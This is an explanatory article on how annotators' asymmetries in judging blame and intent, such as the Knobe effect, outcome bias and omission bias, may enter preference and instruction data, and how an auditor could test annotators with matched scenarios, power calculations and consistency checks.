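# How Annotators' Blame and Intent Asymmetries Pass into Preference and Instruction Data

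## What the asymmetries are and how human judgments become training data

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is beneficial. They also judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly, even if the person who made it could not have foreseen the outcome. Psychologists and philosophers have measured several such asymmetries in judgments of blame and intention since the 1980s. Developers tune language models on answers, labels and comparisons from annotators, also called raters. If annotators carry these asymmetries into their work, the models may learn them.

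### The chairman and the environment

*Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) contains the best-known example, a story with two versions. In the first, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. In the second version, the program will help the environment. The chairman cares just as little, and the environment benefits.

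Knobe gave one version or the other, at random, to 78 people in a Manhattan public park. Of those who read about the harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally. Yet the chairman's state of mind looks the same in both versions, since he foresees the effect and is indifferent to it. People call a foreseen side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful, a pattern known as the side-effect asymmetry, or Knobe effect.

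In a second pair of stories, a lieutenant orders a squad up a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers. Among 42 people, 77 percent called the side effect intentional when it was harmful, and 30 percent did when it was helpful. Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the chairman or lieutenant deserved, from 0 to 6. Across both experiments, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Knobe tentatively suggested that people judge intention differently in the two cases because they assign more blame than praise. Others think readers attribute different attitudes to the two chairmen, and researchers still dispute whether answering this way is a mistake.

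Few findings in social psychology have replicated as well as the chairman story. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) reran 28 published experiments with participants from 36 countries and territories. About half of the effects replicated, and the median effect size (Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation) fell from 0.60 to 0.15. The effect in the chairman story instead rose from 1.45 in Knobe's original to 1.75. Its 7,982 participants rated intention on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.34 for the harm and 2.17 for the help. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) tested the story on a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even wider gap, with 90.5 percent calling the harm intentional and 7.5 percent the help. The gap was narrower among first-generation immigrants and wider among managers,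 but it was large in every group.

At least one attempt to replicate the Knobe effect has failed. An Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), tested 416 university students on eight harm and eight help scenarios and found the asymmetry in none of them. Only 26 students read each scenario, but that is plenty to detect a gap as large as Knobe's, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The difference may come from the scenarios or from the students. Either way, someone auditing a dataset can't assume the effect will appear with new stories and a new population of annotators.

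### The other asymmetries

The **outcome effect** is the tendency to blame people more for the same act, done with the same knowledge, when it happens to end badly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiment, in which 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, the average difference was 0.70. The students knew the odds the physician had known, so the outcome gave them no evidence of how well the physician had reasoned.

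Baron and Hershey deliberately asked about the quality of the thinking rather than blame, because punishing worse results more heavily can be a sensible rule even when the decision was no worse. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw a single ending. Ratings of decision quality averaged 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, replicating the original result. Participants also rated the decision-maker as more *responsible* after success (6.01 out of 7) than after failure (5.51). An auditor who took "responsible" to mean "to blame" would wrongly conclude that success drew more blame than failure.

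*Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025) provides more direct evidence about blame itself. The researchers wrote four versions of each of six everyday stories, combining a neutral or bad intention with a neutral or bad outcome, and 623 people read one version of each story. Bad intentions and bad outcomes both raised blame, but intention counted for much more, with a standardized coefficient of 0.70 against 0.26 for outcome. For praise, outcome counted for more. The blame coefficients come from the participants' own ratings of intention and harm. Participants knew the outcome when they rated intention, so the intention coefficient may include some of the outcome's influence.

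The **blame-praise asymmetry** is people's tendency to blame bad acts more strongly than they praise comparable good ones. It is hard to establish which acts are comparable. In *Asymmetric morality*, Guglielmo and Malle (2019) had people rate how negative or positive various acts were, then used the ratings to match the acts or to adjust for any remaining mismatch. For example, setting fire to one's house for the insurance money was rated exactly as negative as paying a month's rent for a family facing eviction was rated positive. In their first study, with 182 students, blame averaged 3.71 and praise 2.89 on scales up to 5. In the second, with better matching, the difference nearly disappeared (4.21 against 3.99, on scales up to 7). Pooling seven samples from four studies gave a d of 0.34, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The asymmetry is therefore probably real, but it is modest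 and does not appear reliably across study designs.

In the replication by Klein and colleagues, blame for the chairman's harm exceeded praise for his help by a d of 2.42, probably because he is callous in both versions. His indifference to the environment makes the harm worse and the help less praiseworthy, so the two stories don't compare a good act and a bad act of equal weight. The result therefore doesn't show how much blame exceeds praise in general.

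Guglielmo and Malle found a more consistent difference, which is that people make finer distinctions when they blame than when they praise. In their second study, participants judged someone who thought about an act, wanted to do it, or planned to do it. Blame rose from 3.13 for thinking to 3.60 for wanting and 4.40 for planning, while praise rose from 3.47 to 3.52 to 3.87. Annotators who judge this way would record more detail about wrongdoers' mental states than about benefactors'.

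The **negativity effect** is the greater weight people give to bad information than to equally strong good information. Most people who are told that a colleague is generous and dishonest form an impression closer to dishonest. Guglielmo and Malle describe decades of research in which negative traits shaped impressions far more than positive ones did, but they note that the evidence for moral judgment is more mixed. An experiment on a related idea gives reason for caution. In 1993, Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine themselves as jurors in a custody case between an average parent and one with both stronger virtues and stronger faults. The second parent was chosen by 64 percent of participants when they were asked whom to award custody and by 55 percent when they were asked whom to deny it, as if virtues weighed more in selecting and faults in rejecting. When Klein and colleagues repeated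 this with 7,901 people, the figures were 45.5 and 47.6 percent. If faults simply outweighed virtues, fewer than half should have awarded that parent custody and more than half should have denied it, but both figures were below half.

**Omission bias** is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player who is to meet the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both, John wants the same thing, Ivan falls ill and John wins. The students rated John's morality in each ending from 0 (not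 immoral at all) down to −100. In this and related experiments, participants often rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and many justified the difference by saying that omissions do not cause the outcome. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, lists one, by Jamison and colleagues in 2020, in which 313 participants again judged harm by acting more harshly, with effects of d = 0.45 and upwards.

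### Why a dataset may show one and not another

Each asymmetry needs its own comparison, and a collection of labels will often contain the material for some comparisons and not for others.

| Asymmetry | What differs | What the annotator judges |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect asymmetry | A foreseen side effect is harmful or helpful | Whether the agent brought it about intentionally |
| Outcome effect | The same act ends badly or well | How much blame the agent deserves, or how good the decision was |
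| Blame-praise asymmetry | The act is bad, or good to the same degree | How much blame or praise the agent deserves |
| Negativity effect | Good and bad facts about one person or thing, side by side | The overall impression |
| Omission bias | The agent causes a harm or lets it happen | How wrong the agent's conduct was |

A dataset that contains only wrongdoing can show an outcome effect or omission bias, but it can't be used to measure praise because it has no good acts. A dataset that records only whether an act was intentional may show a strong Knobe effect but contain no information about blame. An auditor wants matched scenarios, which are identical except for one feature, so that a difference in the ratings can come only from that feature. Datasets collected for other purposes rarely contain them.

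The same pair of stories can also produce two asymmetries. People call the chairman's harm intentional more often than his help, and they blame him for the harm more than they praise him for the help. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues separated the answers by whether respondents called the side effect intentional. Among those who did, blame for the harm averaged 5.34 out of 6 and praise for the help 3.90. Among those who called it unintentional, the averages were 3.70 and 2.32. Blame exceeded praise by about 1.4 points in each group, so disagreement about intention cannot account for the whole gap. Correcting the intention labels in a dataset could therefore leave most of a slant in blame untouched. However, only 86 people called the help intentional, and they may be unusual in other ways.

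### How judgments reach a model

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. The developer then turns it into a tuned model by training it further on material that people have written or judged. Human judgments enter that material in three main forms.

To produce a written demonstration, an annotator reads a prompt and writes the answer a good assistant should give. Developers collect many of these prompts and answers as instruction data and train the model to imitate the answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a prompt tells the chairman's story and asks whether he meant to harm the environment. An annotator who writes "Yes, he knew and went ahead anyway" gives the model a verdict, a reason and perhaps a tone to copy. If the same annotator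 answers the version in which he helps the environment with "No, that was just a by-product", the asymmetry enters the data across two examples that nobody is likely to read together.

Category labels are more compact because the annotator only picks from a fixed list, such as "harmful" and "harmless" or "at fault" and "not at fault". Developers use the labels to train classifiers that filter training text or screen a model's answers. They also rewrite labeled stories as questions and answers, which turns the labels into instruction data. The label records the verdict but not the reasoning, so a reader of the finished dataset cannot tell whether an annotator chose "at fault" because the driver was careless or because the accident was terrible.

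For preference pairs, annotators see two answers to one prompt and record which they prefer, rather than saying what the right answer is. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly. In either case, annotators judge the chairman only indirectly, by choosing between answers about him. An annotator who thinks the chairman acted intentionally may still prefer an answer that denies it, because that answer is clearer or better argued.

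Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of answers A and B. The probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If annotators compared A and B a hundred times and chose A in sixty, the best fit is the difference at which the formula returns 0.60. Solving for it gives

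$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

A 75 percent preference corresponds to a difference of about 1.10, and a 90 percent preference to about 2.20. The formula gives the same difference, 0.41, whether a hundred people each lean slightly towards A or sixty firm supporters outvote forty firm opponents.

Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter, since adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing. If annotators chose between "intentional" and "not intentional" answers in the same proportions as Knobe's participants, the "intentional" answer would win 82 percent of comparisons for the harmful version, and its reward would be about 1.52 higher. For the helpful version, it would win 23 percent, and its reward would be about 1.21 lower. Neither gap alone would reveal the asymmetry, which is the difference between them, roughly 2.7, so an auditor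 needs both versions of the story to compute it. Real annotators comparing longer answers would almost certainly split less sharply.

### What must hold for an asymmetry to reach a model

A habit of human judgment passes into a tuned model's behavior through three steps, and the transfer stops if any of them fails.

*The asymmetry can enter the data only if annotators show it while annotating.* People who show it in a psychology experiment may not show it at work. Even small changes in design matter. In Baron and Hershey's experiment, each student rated both endings of every case. Students gave identical ratings to 46 percent of the matched pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. An annotator comparing two long answers also has to consider accuracy, tone and length, and may hardly notice how each answer assigns blame.

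*The recorded data must keep the asymmetry.* Written guidelines may tell annotators to ignore outcomes, and developers may discard items on which annotators disagree, either of which could weaken it. Majority voting can enlarge it. If each of five annotators independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing a given label, the majority will choose that label about 68 percent of the time.

*Training must transmit it.* The reward model has to learn the slant itself, rather than some other feature of the answers annotators liked, and the language model has to change in response. Behavior after tuning does not show whether this happened. A tuned model that calls the chairman's harm intentional and his help unintentional may have learned to do so from the human writing used to train the base model, before any annotator was involved.

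## Testing annotators for asymmetries that count as errors

An audit begins with the annotators, but before testing them the auditor has to decide what counts as an error, since a difference between two ratings isn't necessarily one. This is difficult for judgments of intention, because researchers have argued for two decades over whether the people in Knobe's experiment made a mistake.

### Is the side-effect asymmetry a mistake?

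Cova reviews the dispute in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*. Some researchers hold that moral evaluation distorts judgments of intention. On their account, people do not normally count a side effect as intentional, but they want to blame the chairman who harms the environment, so they attribute to him an intention that would justify the blame. Nobody is eager to praise the chairman who helps it, so people still judge his side effect unintentional. An annotator who reasons this way gets the order wrong, since blame is supposed to depend on intention.

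Cova finds this account too narrow. People whose brain damage has blunted their emotional reactions also show the asymmetry, as do readers of a story with almost no moral content. In the story, a chairperson doesn't care that a new program will lower sales in New Jersey. Most readers said the chairperson lowered sales intentionally, but when the program raised sales instead, most said the chairperson did not raise them intentionally. A wish to blame can't explain this difference, because readers gave no more blame for the fall than praise for the rise.

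Asking people to choose among four descriptions of an act may hide their judgments of intention rather than correct them. When Guglielmo and Malle gave people this choice for the harmful chairman in 2010, 86 percent picked the description with "knowingly" as the most accurate and only 1 percent picked "intentionally". That could mean people say "intentionally" only because a yes-or-no question leaves them no better word. But Cova then tried the same method on a story in which the chairman harms the environment as a means to his end. Most philosophical theories would count that harm as plainly intentional, yet few people chose "intentionally" there either.

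Knobe's *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* (2010) takes the opposing view that the asymmetries are not errors. It argues that moral considerations belong to the basic abilities people use to make sense of minds and causes. In an earlier version of Knobe's theory, the concept of intentional action exists to pick out whatever matters for praise and blame. On this account, people blame an agent for a harm she only foresaw but praise her for a good effect only if she aimed at it, so they apply a looser test of intent to bad effects. A story about a woman who fills in a pond to prevent mosquitoes counted against that version. She knows this will sadden the children who play there, and she deeply regrets it, yet most readers said she did not sadden them intentionally. Knobe has since revised the theory to allow for the agent's attitude.

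The simple bias account now looks weaker, but the dispute is still open. An auditor can work without resolving it by taking the standard from the annotation guidelines. If they define "intentional" as "the agent was trying to bring this about", an annotator who says yes for the indifferent chairman has misapplied the definition. If they leave the word in its ordinary sense, the same answer may be correct. The auditor then can't score the asymmetry as an error, but can report it and ask whether the developer wants a model that uses the word this way.

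Narrower questions, such as "Did he know it would happen?" and "Was he trying to make it happen?", make errors easier to identify because each has the same correct answer for both chairmen. But they may not remove the asymmetry. Cova describes work by Pettit and Knobe in which people were also more willing to say that the chairman *desired* the harm than that he desired the help.

### When harsher blame after harm is an error

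We have a better standard for outcomes, because most people reject the outcome effect once they can see it. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) uses a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes to answer the phone. In one version, Anna comes back to find her son drowned, and in the other, Beth finds hers standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people read about only one mother, and in another, 95 people read about both and rated each.

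| Judgment | Gap when people read one ending (d) | Gap when people read both (d) | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who read both stories may have wanted to look consistent, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did when they repeated their earlier answers. However, Kneer and Machery also put the principle to 121 people who had read no stories. They described two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, one of whom causes a disaster by pure chance. About three quarters agreed that the two are equally blameworthy, but only just over half thought they deserve equal punishment. An auditor can therefore call outcome-driven blame an error by most annotators' own standards, but has much less reason to say the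 same of outcome-driven punishment.

A bad ending may still tell people something relevant. In a third experiment, with 566 people, readers thought both mothers had the same knowledge and beliefs, but the drowning made the mother look more careless. Those who read about it put the probability of an accident at 59 percent on average, against 47 percent for those who read about the safe return. They also agreed more strongly that she should have seen the danger (5.72 against 5.18 out of 7).

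Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, propose that people judge accidents mainly by how negligent the agent seems, assume negligence when a story doesn't mention it, and assume more of it when the result is worse. They tested this with 300 people and a story about a man who hears noises upstairs, arms himself and kills a man in his daughter's bedroom. The victim turns out to be either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend. On scales from 0 to 10, people assigned 2.00 points more punishment and 1.12 points more blame when the victim was the boyfriend. After accounting for how negligent and how intentional people thought the killing was, the researchers found that the gap in punishment fell to 0.31, indistinguishable from zero, and the gap in blame reversed to −0.59. In a second experiment, however, which used a sharper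 contrast between a death and no harm at all, the outcome had a strong direct effect on punishment.

Both teams agree that outcomes affect blame largely by changing how negligent the person seems, but they disagree about whether this is a mistake. Kneer and Machery favor hindsight bias as the explanation, and point out that in law and ethics negligence depends on what was probable when the person acted. Nobes and colleagues suggest that people may be updating sensibly, since careless people do have more accidents.

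It seems to me to depend on the story.

If readers don't know how dangerous five minutes beside a bath is, the drowning gives them some evidence. Baron and Hershey's readers already knew the odds, so they learned nothing new from a death. An auditor who wants differences in blame to count as errors should therefore state the odds and the precautions in the story.

Even then, some of the effect may remain. Nobes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis in which Garmess is unarmed and only calls out. People still blamed him slightly more when the victim was innocent. Alicke's explanation is that people blame first and then adjust their view of the agent's carelessness to fit. Ratings of blame and negligence collected from the same person in one sitting can't rule out this explanation.

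### Wrongness, blame and punishment are different questions

The size of an outcome effect also depends on what the annotator has to rate. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) used stories that independently varied whether the agent wanted to cause harm, whether she believed she would, and whether harm followed. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and either his hand burns or he happens to let go and isn't burned. Separate groups of 160 people answered different questions about the same stories.

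The agent's belief accounted for 62 percent of the variation in ratings of how *wrong* the behavior was, her desire for 21 percent and the consequence for 3 percent. The consequence accounted for 22 percent of the variation in ratings of how much *blame* she deserved, 20 percent for punishment and 3 percent for permissibility. A team that switches its label from "wrong" to "blameworthy" could therefore see consequences start to affect its ratings without any change in its annotators.

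Kneer and Machery disagree with Cushman about whether blame judgments resemble judgments of wrongness or of punishment. In their experiments, blame followed the same pattern as wrongness, and only punishment differed. The two studies used different stories, and Cushman's gave less detail about precautions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Whichever view is right, the auditor should use the exact wording of the dataset's question.

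In a further experiment, Cushman had Jenny's partner let go of her metal but then burn himself on another piece. People blamed Jenny markedly less than when nobody got hurt, even though she had done the same thing. The harmless version of a test story must therefore contain no harm from any source, or the outcome effect will look bigger than it is.

### Building the test

The test centers on a story in four versions, which vary whether the agent means to cause harm and whether harm occurs. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) provides a convenient template. Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. He either knows this or doesn't, and the season is either dry, so that many people fall ill, or rainy, so that nobody does. Stuart and Kneer asked 513 people how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether he knew about,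 wanted and intentionally caused the pollution. Participants read about a human, a company or a robot in the role of Jarvis. His knowledge had a substantial effect on how wrong they judged the action to be, while the outcome had a very small effect.

But knowing about a harm is different from intending it, so the template needs to change. Cushman's welding story can replace it, with the odds of a burn added to answer the objection about negligence. Jenny's partner wears the gloves the workshop requires, and she knows that about one weld in fifty still burns the person holding the metal. In two versions she picks this weld because she hopes to burn him, and in the other two she only wants to finish the sculpture. In each pair, his hand burns in one version and not in the other. The wording is otherwise the same in all four.

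To test for the side-effect asymmetry, the auditor needs a separate pair of stories, one with a harmful side effect and one with a helpful one. A new pair is safer than the chairman story, which some annotators will recognize. A morally neutral pair, like the New Jersey sales story, is also useful, because if annotators show the asymmetry there too, a wish to blame is probably not the reason.

These items should sit among ordinary ones, in the same format and at the same pace, because working conditions can change the result. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which people judged harm while a second task occupied their attention. Participants could still tell accidents from deliberate acts, but they judged the accidents more harshly than they would have otherwise. An annotator rushing to meet a quota may do the same, and a questionnaire without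 time pressure would miss it.

No annotator should see two versions of the same story, because comparing them side by side shrinks the asymmetry (which is also why such a comparison might serve as a remedy). Cushman avoided this problem by writing eight versions of each of eight stories and having every participant read all eight stories, each in a different version. Using several stories also guards against mistaking a quirk of one story for a habit of the annotators.

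### Turning ratings into contrasts

Suppose 200 annotators each read one version of the welding story, 50 per version, and rate Jenny's blame from 1 to 7. These mean ratings are invented:

| | Partner burned | Partner not burned |
|---|---|---|
| Jenny meant to burn him | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Jenny did not mean to | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Write $\bar y$ for a mean rating, with M or U for meant or unmeant and H or N for harm or none. The intention contrast is the average difference that meaning it makes:

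$$I = \frac{\bar y_{MH} + \bar y_{MN}}{2} - \frac{\bar y_{UH} + \bar y_{UN}}{2} = 5.7 - 3.0 = 2.7$$

The outcome contrast for unintended harm is the difference between the two versions in the bottom row:

$$O = \bar y_{UH} - \bar y_{UN} = 3.4 - 2.6 = 0.8$$

Suppose also that ratings within each version have a standard deviation $s$ of 1.8, which is similar to the spread Kneer and Machery observed. With $n$ = 50 annotators per version, the standard error of the outcome contrast is

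$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 1.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{50}} = 0.36$$

The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.36, or from 0.09 to 1.51. These annotators probably blame Jenny more when her partner burns his hand, but the effect could be trivial or very large. Averaging the outcome differences in the two rows gives 0.9, with a narrower interval from 0.40 to 1.40 because it uses all 200 ratings. But this average mixes accidents with deliberate attempts, and the auditor may care only about accidents.

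The side-effect contrast works the same way if "yes, intentional" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, since the mean is then the share of yes answers. If 39 of 50 annotators call the harmful side effect intentional and 14 of another 50 call the helpful one intentional, the contrast is 0.78 − 0.28 = 0.50, with an interval from about 0.33 to 0.67.

How many annotators does this take? To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5 percent threshold, the number per version is roughly

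$$n = \frac{15.7\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a difference of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.8, that comes to 80 per version. The 50 in the example gave only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8. For a difference of half a point, the number rises to about 204.

Published effect sizes suggest that some asymmetries take far more annotators to detect than others. Kneer and Machery found blame gaps of 0.39 for the bath story and 0.33 for a story about a toymaker among people who read one ending. Detecting gaps of that size would take roughly 100 to 145 annotators per version. The Knobe effect was much larger in the replication by Klein and colleagues (d = 1.75), so fewer than ten per version would be enough. A test with 30 annotators who each read one story could therefore easily detect a Knobe effect but miss an outcome effect, even if the annotators had both.

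Rotation reduces the number of annotators needed, because each one rates both outcomes, though in different stories. The auditor calculates the difference between each annotator's ratings for the two outcomes, then averages these differences. If they have a standard deviation of 1.5 (another invented figure), 28 annotators are enough to detect an average difference of 0.8.

To conclude that any asymmetry among annotators is negligible, the auditor should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible, say half a point either way, and require the whole interval to fall inside that range. It is not enough for the interval to include zero. With 50 annotators per version, the interval is about 1.4 points wide, which is too wide to fit inside a one-point range.

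### Checking whether the answers are stable

All of this assumes that a rating reflects a judgment the annotator would make again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption often fails because people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They recommend repeating items in a later session, rewording them without changing the meaning, changing the presentation order, and comparing answers to different items about the same value.

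They then looked for instability in two existing collections of ratings on 100-point scales, PRISM (people's scores for chatbot answers) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful prompts are). They paired very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 percent) in PluriHarms.

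In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved an identical prompt and answer. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to measurement faults such as careless reading, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases and depend on the researchers' interpretation of the content.

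PluriHarms examined seven pairs of prompts that 100 annotators had rated. Three pairs meant the same thing in different words, yet 16.7 percent of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but 7.9 percent of paired ratings scored the less harmful prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points. With so few pairs, the exact percentages may not hold for other prompts.

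Less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They also report that filtering moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100, but in their detailed analysis, 13.19 is the gap between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only half of that gap, about 6.6 points.

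Filtering does not necessarily make the labels more accurate. An annotator who rates nearly every prompt at 100 will look perfectly consistent, while one who uses the whole scale has more room to contradict themselves. This could explain part of the correlation, in which case the filter would favor annotators who rate nearly everything as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't use these traits to screen for it when hiring.

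For the matched scenarios, unstable answers mostly mean that the auditor needs more annotators. Random instability adds spread to the ratings, which makes an effect look smaller relative to that spread. If ratings of repeated items correlate at $r$, the observed effect size is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{r}$, and the required number of annotators grows by a factor of $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.6, a true d of 0.50 appears as 0.39, and the auditor needs about two thirds more annotators. Repeating a few items per annotator is enough to estimate $r$.

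Consistency checks can't replace the matched scenarios, because an annotator with a stable asymmetry will pass all of them. Someone who always blames the unlucky driver more than the lucky one will give the same answers next week, even if the questions are reworded or reordered.

### Could strain shift annotators' judgments?

Some instability might come from annotators' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or distressing material changes what annotators prefer, so preference pairs reflect the annotator's condition as well as the quality of the answers. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis on preference data. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with much less from people who compare answers.

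Their argument about averaging is sound whether or not the hypothesis turns out to be true. If each annotator's state $s$ affects the chance of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$, a reward model learns from the average over all the states in which people worked:

$$\bar p(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sigma\big(r(y \mid s) - r(y' \mid s)\big)\right]$$

$r(y \mid s)$ is the value an annotator in state $s$ places on the answer, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose rested annotators prefer a harsh verdict 50 percent of the time, strained annotators prefer it 60 percent of the time, and strained annotators supply 40 percent of the labels. Annotators overall then prefer the harsh verdict 54 percent of the time. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of that 54 percent more precise. The effect of strain would cancel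 out only if strain pushed some annotators toward harshness and others away from it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five testable predictions, set effect-size thresholds for a first audit, and note which predictions require data that only developers hold. They also plan a pilot study to search public models' answers for an unusually intense style of emotional support. They have not yet shown that this style can be measured reliably, and finding it would not show what caused it.

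An auditor with access to the annotators can test the idea more directly by randomly assigning matched scenarios to the beginning or end of a shift and comparing the outcome contrasts. The experiments on divided attention give some reason to expect harsher judgments of accidents late in the day. But detecting a change in a contrast takes far more data than detecting the contrast itself. With the invented figures from the welding example and one story per annotator, detecting a 0.8-point change between early and late would take about 640 annotators, compared with 160 for the contrast itself.

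## Checking whether annotators' backgrounds change their labels

Recruiting a wider mix of annotators can weaken an asymmetry in their labels only if some groups show it less than others. Researchers have looked for group differences in several large sets of labels, mostly ratings of offensive language. They disagree about which differences are real, and much of the disagreement results from one statistical choice.

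### Estimating a group difference

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether older annotators rate more harshly than younger ones. Comparing the two averages isn't enough. The older annotators may have received nastier texts, and a few very strict people can pull up the average of a small group. A mixed-effects regression allows for both. If annotator $j$ rates item $i$, the model is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_j + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

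$G_j$ is 1 for an older annotator and 0 for a younger one, so $\beta_1$ is the difference between the groups. The model has two random intercepts: $u_i$ is how much harsher the ratings of item $i$ are than those of a typical item, and $v_j$ is how much harsher annotator $j$ is than other people in the same group. $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains.

Leaving out $v_j$ usually changes the estimate of $\beta_1$ very little, but makes it look much more certain than it is. Fifty ratings from one strict 62-year-old reveal a lot about her and little about other people in their sixties. Without $v_j$, the regression counts them as fifty independent pieces of evidence about the group. If each annotator rates $m$ items, and stable differences between annotators make up a share $\rho$ of the variation that the items don't explain, the reported standard error is too small by a factor of about

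$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 50 items per annotator and $\rho$ = 0.24, the factor is 3.6, so a group difference that seems to be seven standard errors from zero is only about two away.

### Two analyses of the same ratings

To collect offensiveness ratings for the POPQUORN dataset, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited 262 people to match the US population in sex, age and race. Each person rated about 50 of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Black annotators rated the same comment 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators did, and Hispanic annotators rated it 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men's and women's ratings did not differ detectably. Pei and Jurgens warned that classifiers trained on White annotators' labels may underestimate how offensive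 a comment is to Black and Asian people.

Their regression had a term for each comment but none for each annotator. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analyzed the same ratings with both terms, and no annotator characteristic on its own had a 90 percent credible interval that excluded zero. Their main model might have missed a modest demographic difference, though, because it also contained over a hundred features of the text and they set it to shrink small effects towards zero. Their appendix has a simpler and more informative comparison, which reruns the original regression with the same predictors, first without the annotator term and then with it.

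| Comparison | Difference without annotator term (standard error) | Difference with annotator term (standard error) | p-value with annotator term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black vs. Asian | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.24 |
| Hispanic vs. Asian | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) | 0.16 |
| White vs. Asian | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) | 0.46 |
| Age 30–34 vs. over 65 | −0.28 (0.04) | −0.28 (0.15) | 0.07 |

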